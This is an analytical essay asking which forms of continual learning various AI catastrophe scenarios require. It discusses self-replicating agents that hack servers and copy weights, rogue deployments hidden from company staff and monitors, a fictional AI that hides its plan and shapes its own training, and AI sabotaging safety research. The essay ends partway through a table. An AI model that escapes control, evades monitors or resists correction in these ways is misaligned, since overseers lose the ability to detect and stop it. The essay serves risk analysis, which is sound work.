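# Which parts of continual learning dangerous AI scenarios require

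## What continual learning is and how it divides into four abilities

In continual learning, an AI system changes in lasting ways during use, so that its later work benefits from earlier experience. People do this all the time. A new employee who gets lost looking for a meeting room on Monday can find it on Tuesday. The language models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude do much less of it, because their developers train them before release and then stop.

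Some people find that reassuring because they think an AI system that cannot keep learning after release cannot become catastrophically dangerous on its own, whatever harm people may do with it. The University of Bath's *AI poses no existential threat to humanity* (2024), an announcement of joint research with the Technical University of Darmstadt, states plainly that language models pose no existential threat because they cannot learn independently or acquire new skills. The researchers also thought such models were highly unlikely to gain complex reasoning skills, a forecast that has since failed. But someone could still infer "cannot be dangerous" from "cannot learn" without that forecast, so the inference should be tested separately.

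### How a language model comes to know things

A neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections, each with a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit influences another. The weights start out random. During training, a language model predicts the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to improve the next ones. Later rounds of training use people's ratings of the model's answers, or practice on tasks whose results a computer can check. At the end, everything the model has learned is stored in the weights, including French grammar and the date of the Battle of Hastings.

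Then the developer releases the model, and its weights stop changing. It is now a frozen model, and it stays frozen until the developer ships a new version. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, a magazine article from January 2026, gives the example that telling a chatbot it did a good job has no effect on its weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* describes learning and use as separate in time, so the model does not learn while users are talking to it.

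A frozen model can still respond to new information if that information is in its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. Anthropic's *Context windows*, part of the documentation for Claude, compares the window to working memory, as distinct from the large body of text the model was trained on. According to Anthropic's *Parametric memory and context*, the context windows of the company's flagship models hold up to a million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), or about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. Whatever a user explains during a conversation is in this window and shapes the answers that follow. A new session starts with an empty window and the same weights, so nothing from the earlier conversation remains unless something outside the model saved it.

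Chat products can seem to remember their users because the program around the model often saves notes to a database and later pastes the relevant ones into the context window. Transformer compares this to the film *Memento*, whose hero cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body.

An instance is one running copy of a model. A developer may run many instances at once, all with the same weights, but what a user tells one does not reach the others. An agent is a model that has tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and runs in a loop so that it can act over many steps. The program that runs this loop, called the scaffold, controls when the model is called, what goes in its context window and what happens to its output.

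*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, expresses the difference between frozen and learning systems with a formula. Let *z* stand for everything inside the system that could carry information forward (earlier inputs and outputs, stored memories, and the weights). The system's answer to an input *x* is a draw from the distribution p(· | *z*, *x*). In a wholly frozen system, *z* stays at its starting value, so the same question has the same distribution of answers on the first day and the ninetieth. In a system that learns, each exchange and its feedback can alter *z*, so two identical copies will diverge as they work with different users on different tasks.

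### What counts as learning after release

A system is a continual learner if it undergoes persistent updates during deployment, the period in which people are using it. This is close to a yes-or-no matter. Its effectiveness as a learner comes in degrees and depends on whether the updates happen constantly, whether the system gains useful knowledge and capabilities from them efficiently, and whether it avoids catastrophic forgetting, the sudden loss of old abilities when new training overwrites the weights that held them. Researchers first saw this kind of loss in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and it still occurs in large ones. People also forget things and lose skills they don't use, so the last condition is best read as a matter of degree.

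Persistence and forgetting are easy to confuse. A chatbot that starts each morning with an empty context window has returned to its earlier state, so its updates did not persist. If training a model on tax law ruins its Spanish, the update has persisted, but the model has forgotten an earlier skill.

An agent has five main parts that can take a persistent update:

- the weights
- the context window, if a session runs for very long or a summary of it passes into the next one
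- memory banks, which are stores outside the model that hold notes or compressed records
- the scaffold, for instance when someone adds a step that makes the agent check its work
- the tools, for instance when the agent writes a small program and keeps it for later use

New model releases are hard to classify. A developer who trains on a year of user conversations and ships a successor has turned experience into better weights. Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude such releases from continual learning because they don't involve continuous and autonomous adaptation to experience. This exclusion is sensible when releases come months apart, but harder to justify as they become more frequent. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has updated its Composer model from live use as often as every five hours.

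Updates alone do not guarantee that later work benefits. An agent can fill a notebook with rubbish. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, measure the benefit directly. They give a system a series of related problems and score it on each one twice, once with its accumulated history and once from a fresh start. The gain on problem *t* is the difference between the two scores:

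*gain(t) = score with history(t) − score without history(t)*

Anything that makes a problem easy or hard for that system affects both scores and cancels out. A very strong model can therefore score well but show no gain if it would have done just as well without past experience.

### Three months in an unfamiliar company

Suppose a wholesaler of spare parts for farm machinery uses an AI agent for three months to help with invoices, deliveries and prices. The model's training included nothing about this company. The agent could improve in four ways during that time.

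The agent could keep records that survive the end of a session and read them later, an ability called durable memory. Suppose an export of unpaid invoices fails in the first week because a colleague has the file open, and the agent writes down the cause. When the export fails again in the ninth week, the agent finds its note and fixes the problem in a minute. Durable memory is very useful, but the agent has to suspect that a relevant record exists and then find it among thousands, and each record it reads takes up room in its context window.

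The agent could also gain persistent knowledge, which means facts and concepts that the model has absorbed and can use without looking them up, as it already uses the fact that Paris is in France. For example, the wholesaler's database stores prices in cents for electrical parts and in dollars for everything else, and a clerk who has worked there for two months no longer looks this up. One way to distinguish persistent knowledge from durable memory is to take away the notes and see what the model still knows. The difference is clearest when nobody thinks to search. An agent that already knows how the company works may notice, halfway through planning a discount, that it would break a promise to a dealer in another region.

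The price-column example comes from one of the test tasks that Asawa and colleagues built. The task consists of 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews, which has this quirk as well as cryptic table and column names. An agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher the fewer it uses, so an agent that has worked out the database's conventions by the tenth question should need far fewer queries for the rest.

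Skill acquisition means becoming able, through experience after release, to do a kind of task the system could not do before. The wholesaler plans its deliveries in a home-made scheduling system, and the agent's first plans send lorries out half empty. A dispatcher returns the plans with corrections. By the tenth week the agent produces workable plans, including plans for routes it has never seen. The unseen routes are evidence of skill because the agent could repeat an old plan just by keeping a record of it. If the agent could have done the job on the first morning with the manual in its context window, it lacked only information and has not acquired a skill. In practice it can be hard to establish that no manual would have been enough, since nobody tries every possible one.

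Adaptation to opponents means changing one's methods as people or systems on the other side change theirs. Suppose the agent discovers that cutting prices on Friday afternoons brings in weekend orders. A competing wholesaler notices this success and starts cutting prices on Friday mornings, so the trick stops working. The agent switches to offering free delivery on large orders, the competitor responds to that too, and so on. This is harder than keeping up with a changing world in general, because a competitor, or a security team hunting an intruder, will look for whatever the other side has come to rely on. In the database task just described, a migration renames tables and makes some of the agent's knowledge out of date, but nobody renamed them to defeat the agent.

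The four abilities partly depend on one another. An agent with no record of what the competitor did last month will adapt poorly, and learning to schedule lorries surely involves learning some facts about them. Even so, an agent might be excellent at one ability and hopeless at another.

### The same ability by different means

An ability is something the agent can do, and a mechanism is the change inside the system that makes it possible. The two are easy to confuse because people often name an ability after the mechanism they expect to produce it.

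An agent's memory can come from a text file or a weight update. The agent can write in a file that a supplier missed its March shipment, or a developer can train the model on the company's logs until it can recall the missed shipment without notes. Either way, the agent will treat that supplier as less reliable in May.

One mechanism can also supply several abilities. The same text file might hold a log of events, a procedure for a job the agent used to get wrong, and a page on the competitor's habits. It is just as hard to predict which abilities weight updates will supply. In test-time training, for example, a model continues to train while people use it. According to an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, this might amount to little more than better memory or a longer context window, or it might add to the model's capabilities, as ordinary training does.

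Some cases are borderline. If the wholesaler's entire handbook fits in the context window and the scaffold loads it every morning, the agent never has to look anything up, and for many purposes it will behave as though it had absorbed the contents, even though it hasn't. This works only while the handbook fits and the model can cope with that much text at once.

The choice of mechanism still makes a practical difference. When Asawa and colleagues kept the full history of earlier problems in Claude Sonnet 4.6's context window, the system captured 25.4% of the possible improvement. It captured 18.2% when the same model, with the same weights, had to maintain its own notepad instead. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), which finds that continual learning is not a single capability, makes a similar distinction. It classifies methods by whether they update the context, the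 weights or a separate memory, and treats the kind of change in the world that the update must handle as a separate question.

### Why the term is too coarse for the claim

The claim that AI without continual learning cannot be catastrophically dangerous is imprecise, because definitions of continual learning differ. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative uses the term only for changes to a model's weights and explicitly excludes chat memory and document retrieval. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognise three levels: information that builds up within a session, storage that lasts across sessions, and changes to the system's own parameters. An ordinary chatbot with a memory feature therefore counts as a continual learner on the first two of these levels, but not under the Oxford definition.

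The Bath researchers ran thousands of experiments and concluded that models manage unfamiliar tasks through in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the context window. They therefore denied that models learn independently. Pacchiardi and colleagues, however, would count learning within a session as continual learning, at the level that is lost when the session ends.

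Other sceptics cite several deficits at once. In October 2024, Yann LeCun, then Meta's AI chief, dismissed the idea that AI threatens humanity, and TechSpot reported him saying that language models lacked persistent memory, reasoning, planning and an understanding of the physical world. Of these, only persistent memory is part of continual learning, and it is just one of the four abilities. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that the lack of continual learning is a major bottleneck to general intelligence, but his argument is about how useful AI can become and doesn't address how much capability a catastrophe would take.

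Agreeing on a definition also would not settle which abilities a dangerous scenario requires. Suppose the wholesaler's agent kept flawless records for three months but never learned to fill a lorry. A definition would settle whether to call it a continual learner, but whether a system like it could do terrible harm depends on what the harm involves. A scheme that runs for months needs some record of what has already happened, and it may or may not need the agent to learn a new trade along the way.

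## What each catastrophe scenario requires, step by step

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) takes eight properties from earlier threat models as necessary for loss of control: agency, autonomous replication, goal misgeneralization (carrying a subtly wrong aim from training into new situations), persuasion, reward hacking (gaming the measure of success), self-preservation, situational awareness and strategic deception. The list includes neither memory nor learning after release, but an AI system could still need memory to keep up a deception for six months. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, loss of control would require several capabilities used in sequence, over long periods and in real-world settings, a combination beyond the systems of February 2026.

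One way to find such hidden requirements is to break a scenario into steps and ask what each step demands. The definitions of the four abilities suggest a rule for this, which is analysis made here and not a finding from any study:

- Work that lasts longer than one session calls for durable memory.
- Work that depends on a mass of unfamiliar detail calls for persistent knowledge.
- A task unlike anything in training calls for skill acquisition.
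- Opponents who respond call for adaptation.

An ability is required if the scenario fails without it, and helpful if the scenario could still happen without it but would be slower, more expensive or less likely. Otherwise it is unnecessary. These grades apply only to the AI system's own abilities, so if people keep notes for the system, the scenario doesn't require it to keep them itself.

### Agents that copy themselves and earn money

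This scenario makes a good test of the rule because researchers have defined it precisely and tried out parts of it. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, wrote the definition for METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. They called the ability "autonomous replication and adaptation". A system has it to the extent that it can do four things by itself:

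- make money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime
- use money or other resources to get more computing power
- install its own weights and scaffold on new machines, and improve itself
- recognise when a strategy is failing and try another

The threshold doesn't require the system to be able to steal its weights from the developer, because the researchers wanted it to be useful even if the weights had already leaked. They were thinking of thousands or millions of copies running for years, which might fine-tune themselves (train themselves further on chosen data) or even train better successors. In 2024, METR added a threat model called rogue replication, which Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) summarise in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* as autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown.

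The 2023 definition includes self-improvement, which is a form of continual learning because it changes the system in a lasting way. It is less clear whether trying another strategy requires continual learning, because an agent can drop a failing plan within one session using only what is in its context window. Agents might also do great harm without meeting every part of the definition, so it helps to examine each step separately.

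The agents first have to get working copies onto new machines. Air and colleagues gave agents a single prompt telling them to break into a server, take its login details and install a complete working model there. Each server had one easy vulnerability and no other defences. Excluding runs in which the model refused, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 29 of 36 attempts (81%) and GPT-5.4 in 12 of 36 (33%). Both copied the weights of Qwen, a model anyone can download, because they had no access to their own. A small Qwen model copied its own weights in a third of its attempts. Claude Opus 4, released nine months before Opus 4.6, succeeded in only 6% of attempts. The improvement since then came from new releases and did not require any model to learn during use.

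Under the rule, copying needs none of the four abilities, because it takes a few hours of familiar work. In one run, a Qwen model took 2 hours and 41 minutes to spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India, breaking in through a different kind of vulnerability each time.

This run also exposes a flaw in the rule. Agents could keep spreading for months without knowing what earlier copies had done, because each new copy received only the original prompt and started attacking the next server, whose address the experimenters had supplied. Long tasks therefore require memory only when later steps depend on earlier ones in ways the agent cannot discover by examining its environment.

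Earning money does require an agent to remember things like its clients, deadlines, passwords and unpaid invoices. An agent that forgot these every day would soon lose its clients. Its email account would hold much of this information, and a searchable inbox already counts as durable memory, so the requirement is real but easy to meet. The records do have to include the relevant details. In one of the 2023 tests, an agent built on GPT-4 had to trick a consenting student into giving up a Harvard password. It delegated the background research to a second agent without mentioning that the student was at Harvard, and got back information on someone else with the same name.

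Persistent knowledge would help an agent work for a client whose files are large and unfamiliar. New skills would let it take more kinds of jobs, but it doesn't need them if it can choose work it already does well. Renting computing power with the proceeds is a short task that requires nothing further.

The agents then have to survive. Cloud companies close suspicious accounts, investigators follow payments, and both change their methods when the old ones stop working, so the agents must adapt to opponents. Tests can easily leave this requirement out. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) uses an automated process that periodically shrinks the agent's services to reclaim resources. This process behaves the same way every time, so one fixed countermeasure could be enough to beat it. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*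 (2025) quotes Anthropic's version of the threat model, which leaves out the opponent altogether because it covers survival "in the absence of human intervention to stop the model".

Perhaps the agents could adapt as a population without any of them learning individually. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) predicts that copies that evade detection better or earn more will outcompete the rest, as in natural selection. But selection needs differences that pass from one copy to the next, and perfect copies of a frozen model with the same prompt and scaffold have none. Some copies would have to alter the prompts, scaffolds or weights they pass on to new copies. The population would then be learning, even if no copy changed after it was installed.

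The evidence that agents could carry out the whole scenario is still thin. Uuk and colleagues rated the evidence on autonomous replication as "speculative" because the two studies they found had conflicting results. But their review only covers systems up to mid-2025, so it misses most of the rise from 6% to 81%.

### A rogue deployment inside an AI company

A rogue deployment is a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It could start inside an AI company if an agent doing software work there had access to the model's weights and launched an extra, unmonitored copy. Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* argues that launching one is easy and might take twenty lines of simple code, but that causing a catastrophe is hard because it would take either a few wildly superhuman actions or a very large number of ordinary ones.

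The launch therefore needs none of the four abilities. The search for a more secure foothold doesn't need them either, at least at first, since even ten processors for one hour could allow thousands of actions. These abilities start to matter when the deployment has to stay hidden for weeks. An agent can inspect a server to see what is running on it, but not to find out what excuse it gave an engineer the week before, so it needs to keep records and hide them too.

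Persistent knowledge would help because a company's internal systems contain many details that appear in no public text. Agents that work there can usually look these up, though each search gives a monitor another chance to notice something suspicious. Skill acquisition seems unnecessary, since developers train these models to write and run AI software.

Adaptation matters once the security staff become suspicious. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that agents inside four leading companies could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them highly robust. However, adaptation might not save a deployment that staff have found. Redwood Research points out that the company knows where its own datacentre is and can shut it down completely. A deployment might also do its damage before anyone looks. Adaptation is therefore helpful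 here but not strictly required.

### AI research that runs beyond human direction

In this scenario, AI systems choose the experiments, run them, build on the results and train their successors, until people can no longer follow or steer the work. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, where this happens within a year.

AI 2027 assumes a lot of learning. In the story, a company called OpenBrain updates Agent-2's weights every day, using data that the previous day's version produced. Its successor, Agent-3, has long-term memory stored as lists of numbers instead of text, and all the agents in a company or a type of job share some memory banks. By September 2027, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 are running at about 50 times human thinking speed. When employees say that "Agent-4" did something, they mean the whole collective.

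This plot would fail early without durable memory. When OpenBrain's human researchers propose an idea, the AIs immediately answer that they tested it three weeks ago and found it unpromising. Without records, copies of the AI would keep repeating one another's failed experiments, but ordinary text files would be enough to prevent this. The number-based memory mainly makes the agents faster and harder for people to monitor.

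Whether the plot needs persistent knowledge depends on how fast research moves. By September OpenBrain is making a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week, so a model frozen for a week would be a year out of date. It could read the new results, but they would soon make up most of its field. At the pace of ordinary research, reading would probably be enough.

Skill acquisition is the hardest to judge. Agent-2 has only mediocre "research taste", meaning a sense of which questions and experiments are worth pursuing, and OpenBrain later builds special training environments to improve this in Agent-3. The story depends on these gains, but a chain of frozen models could provide them if each model trained a better one and was then replaced. The chain as a whole would acquire skills, though no model in it would do so while in use. Pacchiardi and colleagues don't count new releases as continual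 learning. If OpenBrain shipped a new version each month instead of each day, the story would slow down but probably reach the same point. So skill acquisition is helpful here, but it is required only if the whole chain counts as one system.

Adaptation to opponents hardly comes into it, because experiments don't fight back.

The daily updates also depend on OpenBrain, which at one stage devotes two huge datacentres to them. When Chinese spies steal Agent-2's weights, they get the model as it was that morning, and their copy stops learning until someone trains it. An escaped copy would have the same limitation. OpenBrain's safety team finds that Agent-2 could hack into servers, install copies of itself and evade detection, but doubts how well it would do "as weeks roll by".

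### A planned seizure of power

A misaligned system that plans to take power has to hide its aim, gain resources or trust, and deal with the people and rival systems that could stop it. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares imagine such a system, called Sable, built by a company called Galvanic. AI in Context made a video version and listed its changes in *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which quotes the book as giving Sable "a more human-like long-term memory" and comparing its parallel processes to 200,000 brains that share memories and what they learn.

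In SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the company Galvanic runs its AI, Sable, for sixteen hours on hard mathematical problems. During that run, Sable develops a way of thinking that the company's monitors cannot recognise and forms a plan to get free. These steps need no memory that outlasts the run, though Sable ends it able to think in ways it could not at the start.

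The plan then has to outlast the session, which requires some lasting change. Sable knows that Galvanic will train it further on its successful answers, so it repeats certain thoughts while solving the problems, and the training strengthens them. The copies that Galvanic later releases to customers carry the plan in their weights. Because Galvanic makes this change before release, freezing the weights on release day would not have kept the plan out. Relying on frozen weights for safety means assuming that nothing dangerous got in during training.

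After release, the copies steal Sable's weights and gain control of 2,000 processors. They spend months collecting money, contacts and files on individual people, while one central copy coordinates the rest. This part fails without durable memory, though again ordinary files might be enough. Sable considers improving itself but decides against it because further training would change its goals, so for most of the story the main system avoids updating its own weights. It builds a separate specialist biomedical model, which designs a virus. If Sable had neither that expertise nor a way to build a model with it, this step would fail or Sable would have to find another weapon.

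Sable also sabotages rival AI companies and covers its tracks. In a real contest lasting months, governments and competitors would respond, and a system that kept using the same tricks would probably lose. The system would therefore have to adapt, unless nobody noticed in time or those who noticed didn't act. *AI 2027* has an example of the latter. The older model Agent-3 catches Agent-4 by finding that adding random noise to Agent-4's copies improves some of their safety research, as if the copies had been putting effort into sabotage. But a Chinese competitor is only two months behind, and OpenBrain's leaders hesitate to stop.

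Sable doesn't rewrite itself into a superintelligence until three years after it leaves the laboratory. By then disease has reduced humanity to a dwindling population, so the catastrophe doesn't depend on this last and most dramatic learning step.

A different plot would change the requirements. *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, a page on the book's website, explains that the story was meant to be especially slow and comprehensible. Galvanic could instead have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the plot could have skipped straight to superintelligence. That version would need much less memory and adaptation because it has no months of scheming, but it would rely on self-improvement from the start. The video's makers leave out Sable's long-term memory for simplicity, but they add that Sable fine-tunes its own weights, so their version still includes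 another kind of continual learning.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't treat a breakthrough in learning as essential. *Why did you pick this setup?*, another page on the site, lists several possible openings, including a breakthrough in lifelong learning or long-term memory and gradual progress with no qualitative breakthrough.

A seizure of power might not require memory, but only if the harm consists of many similar small acts. Redwood Research describes a model that slightly biases the intelligence analyses it writes, or subtly sabotages safety research, until the errors add up to a disaster. Each answer could come from a separate session with an empty context window, and the errors would still push in the same direction because all the copies have the same weights. A plan with stages, such as earning money and later buying machines with it, still needs a record of the earlier steps.

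### People who use AI to build a weapon or attack infrastructure

The sceptics' claim is about what AI can do on its own, so this scenario doesn't count directly against it. It is still a useful comparison, because people do most of the learning. The attackers choose a target, gather information and materials, build the weapon or break into the network, and change the plan when something goes wrong. The model answers questions one session at a time, and the attackers keep the notes from one session to the next.

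The clearest example of an added ability in *AI 2027* is added knowledge. An outside evaluator fine-tunes a model called Agent-3-mini on publicly available data about biological weapons, after which it gives amateurs alarmingly good instructions. This fine-tuning is a lasting change after release, but it is ordinary training done by people. The much earlier Agent-1 could already have given terrorists substantial help because of its broad knowledge. The scenario is fiction and doesn't show how much such training would add in reality. An attack on a power grid would similarly involve many details of a particular plant, but attackers who had the documents could put them in the context window.

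A new kind of weapon might require skills that no model has yet, but attackers who use known methods don't need such skills. They also adapt their methods themselves, unless they release something that runs without them. Air and colleagues warn that people could deliberately release AI worms, programs that spread by themselves and could find unknown vulnerabilities and survive as defenders respond. Once released, a worm has to adapt on its own, so it needs much the same things as the self-copying agents described above, except perhaps an income.

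### Gradual loss of human influence

Some catastrophe scenarios involve no deliberate plot. In passive loss of control, people hand important decisions to AI systems because competitors do or because they trust the results. The decisions become so complex or opaque that nobody can effectively oversee them. Uuk and colleagues take this category from an earlier edition of the *International AI Safety Report* but leave it out of their review.

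This scenario seems to need none of the four abilities in any one system. For example, a bank could use a frozen model to judge loan applications. Each application is complete in itself, so the model doesn't need to remember any others. A hospital could do the same with referrals, a ministry with benefit claims, and many firms with job applicants. The institutions would keep the records, and the developer would release a better model twice a year, but no model would learn anything in use. After fifteen years, few employees could do this work unaided, and any organisation that went back to human judgement would be slower than its rivals.

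This story is coherent, but it has two problems. The first is that it covers only work that comes in self-contained pieces. Running a department or negotiating a treaty depends on months of accumulated context. If Dwarkesh Patel is right that the lack of continual learning limits how useful AI can be, people will keep many of these jobs and the influence that goes with them. How far the handover goes would then depend on continual learning.

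The other problem is that an institution's memory can easily become the system's memory. Once the bank lets its model search past decisions by itself, the model has durable memory under the definition used here. The bank could forbid this, but most banks would probably have little reason to, because the feature would be useful and cheap.

So a serious loss of influence is possible with none of the four abilities, though probably not a nearly complete one. The loss would also be easier to reverse than a seizure of power, because these systems don't resist when people take a decision back, even if doing so has become difficult. The scenario on the book's website avoids this limit because it starts gradually but ends in a planned seizure of power. AI spreads through the economy and mostly behaves, until one day the systems could cut people out if they worked together. From that point on, the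 scenario has the same requirements as any other planned seizure of power.

The grades in the table are judgements about the typical version of each scenario, and a change of plot can change them.

| Scenario | Durable memory | Persistent knowledge | Skill acquisition | Adaptation to opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue deployment inside an AI company | **Required:** it must keep track for weeks of what it has hidden and told people | **Helpful:** internal systems are unfamiliar, but agents can look things up | **Unnecessary:** developers already train models to write and run AI software | **Helpful:** staff may investigate, but the harm could come first |
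| Agents that copy themselves and earn money | **Required:** income depends on past promises, accounts and debts | **Helpful:** some clients' work is full of unfamiliar detail | **Helpful:** new skills widen the choice of jobs, but familiar jobs can pay the bills | **Required:** cloud companies and investigators change their methods |
| AI research beyond human direction | **Required:** later experiments build on earlier results | **Helpful:** models can read new results unless the field moves extremely fast | **Helpful:** each frozen generation can train a more skilled one | **Unnecessary:** experiments don't fight back |
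| Planned seizure of power | **Required:** a plan with stages needs a record of the earlier ones | **Helpful:** it speeds up work in unfamiliar institutions | **Helpful:** much of the plan consists of familiar tasks such as hacking and persuasion | **Required:** governments and rivals respond, unless they notice too late or fail to act |
| People using AI for a weapon or an attack | **Unnecessary:** the attackers keep the records | **Helpful:** people can add specialist knowledge by further training | **Helpful:** only a new kind of weapon would call for new skills | **Unnecessary:** the attackers change the plan, except after releasing a worm |
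| Gradual loss of human influence | **Helpful:** it extends the handover to work that isn't self-contained | **Helpful:** it makes AI more useful inside each institution | **Helpful:** it lets AI take over more kinds of job | **Unnecessary:** people hand over the decisions willingly |

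## What frozen models can already do

Judging how much danger continual learning would add requires knowing what models can do without it. Those abilities grew quickly in 2026 because developers kept releasing better models.

### Three substitutes for learning on the job

Most of what a frozen model can do comes from broad training before release. A new employee usually knows one trade and learns the rest on the job. A language model has already been trained on much of what people have written about almost every trade, and on a great many tasks, so it has less left to learn. This training can be very inefficient and still be worthwhile, because the developer does it once and every instance benefits. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, replying to an essay by Patel (2025), put the computation in a human lifetime at perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations and expected training runs of 10²⁷ soon, each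 equal to more than 3,000 lifetimes. But the training data still wouldn't include the fact that the farm-machinery wholesaler stores some of its prices in cents, because that fact appears only in the company's own database.

A frozen model can also solve problems by trial and error within one long session, because the result of each attempt enters its context window and can inform the next. Patel noticed this when he wrote essays with a model. Its first few paragraphs were bad, but after he rewrote them and showed it his versions, it made better suggestions for the next paragraph. The improvement was lost when the session ended.

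Very long sessions also overflow the context window, so the scaffold replaces older text with a summary that can omit important details. Patel complained that Claude Code, a coding agent, would often undo an optimisation they had worked out together because the summary left out the reason for it. The blogger thezvi, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, suggested explaining the optimisation in a code comment, as human programmers do. Such a comment stays in the file after the session, so it is already a simple durable memory and goes slightly beyond what a long session can do by itself.

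The developer can also replace the model every few months. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares one such replacement, from OpenAI, with the older GPT-5.6 Sol at hacking real software and hardware with no planted weaknesses. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones, but neither model solved any "Elite" challenges, the top category. However, the developer decides when to release a new version, and that version may know nothing about a particular user's work. Agents running on stolen weights would not get these new versions, but they could switch to a newer model that anyone can download.

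### Patel's case that frozen models cannot replace workers

By June 2025 Patel had spent more than a hundred hours building tools with language models for his podcast. He used them to rewrite automatic transcripts, pick out clips and help draft essays. These are short, self-contained tasks that ought to suit a language model, but he rated the results five out of ten. He was more bothered that the models never improved, whereas his human editors had become very good by noticing what worked and adjusting.

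Patel thought that notes were all a user could give a model, and he compared this to teaching the saxophone to a series of students. The teacher sends each student away after the first mistake and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. Nobody would learn the saxophone this way, however good the notes became.

He concluded that if AI progress stopped there, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. Models could do many parts of a job but couldn't build up the context that makes an employee useful. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. He expected AI to become much more valuable at that point, partly because copies could share what they learned.

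Other writers doubted that learning was the main obstacle. Greenblatt thought that something else held models back at most useful tasks. In software engineering, for instance, they were bad at working alone or just confused, and a better model can fix that without learning during use. He also thought that some fine-tuning on a user's feedback would probably solve Patel's podcast problem, but that nobody had made it an easy feature. Such fine-tuning is a lasting change after release, though, so it is continual learning done by hand and doesn't show that models can do without it. The saxophone comparison didn't persuade thezvi, who pointed out that a user can give a model a million tokens of notes, build tools for it, and restart it from the same state as often as necessary.

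The comparison also fits long sessions poorly, because a frozen model in one is more like a student who practises all day and forgets everything overnight. That student will never have a career in music but might learn a piece in time to play it that evening.

A related view is that a model with frozen skills isn't generally intelligent, however many skills it has, because intelligence is the ability to learn new ones. Greenblatt observed that people often count how fast someone learns on the job as part of intelligence. He distinguished this from what IQ tests measure, where feedback comes quickly, and thought AI systems were relatively worse at learning from slow feedback. By this definition, frozen models do lack something, but they can still be dangerous because causing harm may take only a few specific skills. Continual learning wouldn't guarantee intelligence in this sense, because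 a system could keep updating its weights and still need thousands of examples to learn what a person learns from two.

Patel's argument applies less well to dangerous scenarios than to his own examples, which depend on one person's unwritten tastes. A model can discover those tastes only from that person's reactions. An agent intruding in a computer network gets a response to almost everything it tries, so it can learn a great deal about the network in one session.

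### Why Patel changed his mind

Earlier in 2026, Patel would still have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November, Patel (2026) wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

One of Patel's reasons was that AI already speeds up AI research. METR spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company was progressing on well-scoped tasks twice as fast as a year before, probably mostly because it used AI so heavily. Patel also cited Anthropic's own estimate that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Over one summer, the heaviest users among OpenAI's researchers went from using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day to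 using over $7,000 worth. METR's finding is the most informative because it comes from outside the company and concerns the speed of progress. OpenAI's figure measures only how much AI its researchers used.

Mathematics was another reason. According to Patel, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. The problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Guillen (2026), in *Happy, those able to know the causes of things*, attributes OpenAI's September result on these equations to an "internal LLM", a large language model that the company had not released. We can't tell from this description whether the weights stayed fixed, since a company can keep training a model while it works on a problem. The result does show that an AI system can make a major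 discovery in under four days, without months of experience on the job, but it is weaker evidence that a model with frozen weights can do so.

The philosopher Toby Ord sees very little evidence that current systems can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replied that they had solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability, and that AI research needs it less than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand things, so a new concept can matter more to them than a hundred settled conjectures. AI companies mostly want training methods that work, and they can find these by trying many ideas.

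These arguments suggest that frozen models, which don't learn while in use, could speed up the research that eventually produces models that do. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, had made much the same point in reply to the 2025 essay. He gave even odds that AI would learn on the job by the end of 2028, four years before Patel's date, because he expected automated programmers to speed up the research. The arguments are weakest when they move from mathematics to AI research. A computer can check a formal proof, but a training method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, and finding out can take weeks and a lot of money. Someone also has to decide which large experiments are worth running.

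### Breaking into a hardened network

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a range representing a small, weakly defended company, and that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

By December, two OpenAI models had beaten a much harder range. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models compromised the network without human help. The network had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in, and the institute had spent five months building it. The table gives the results reported in Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

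| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
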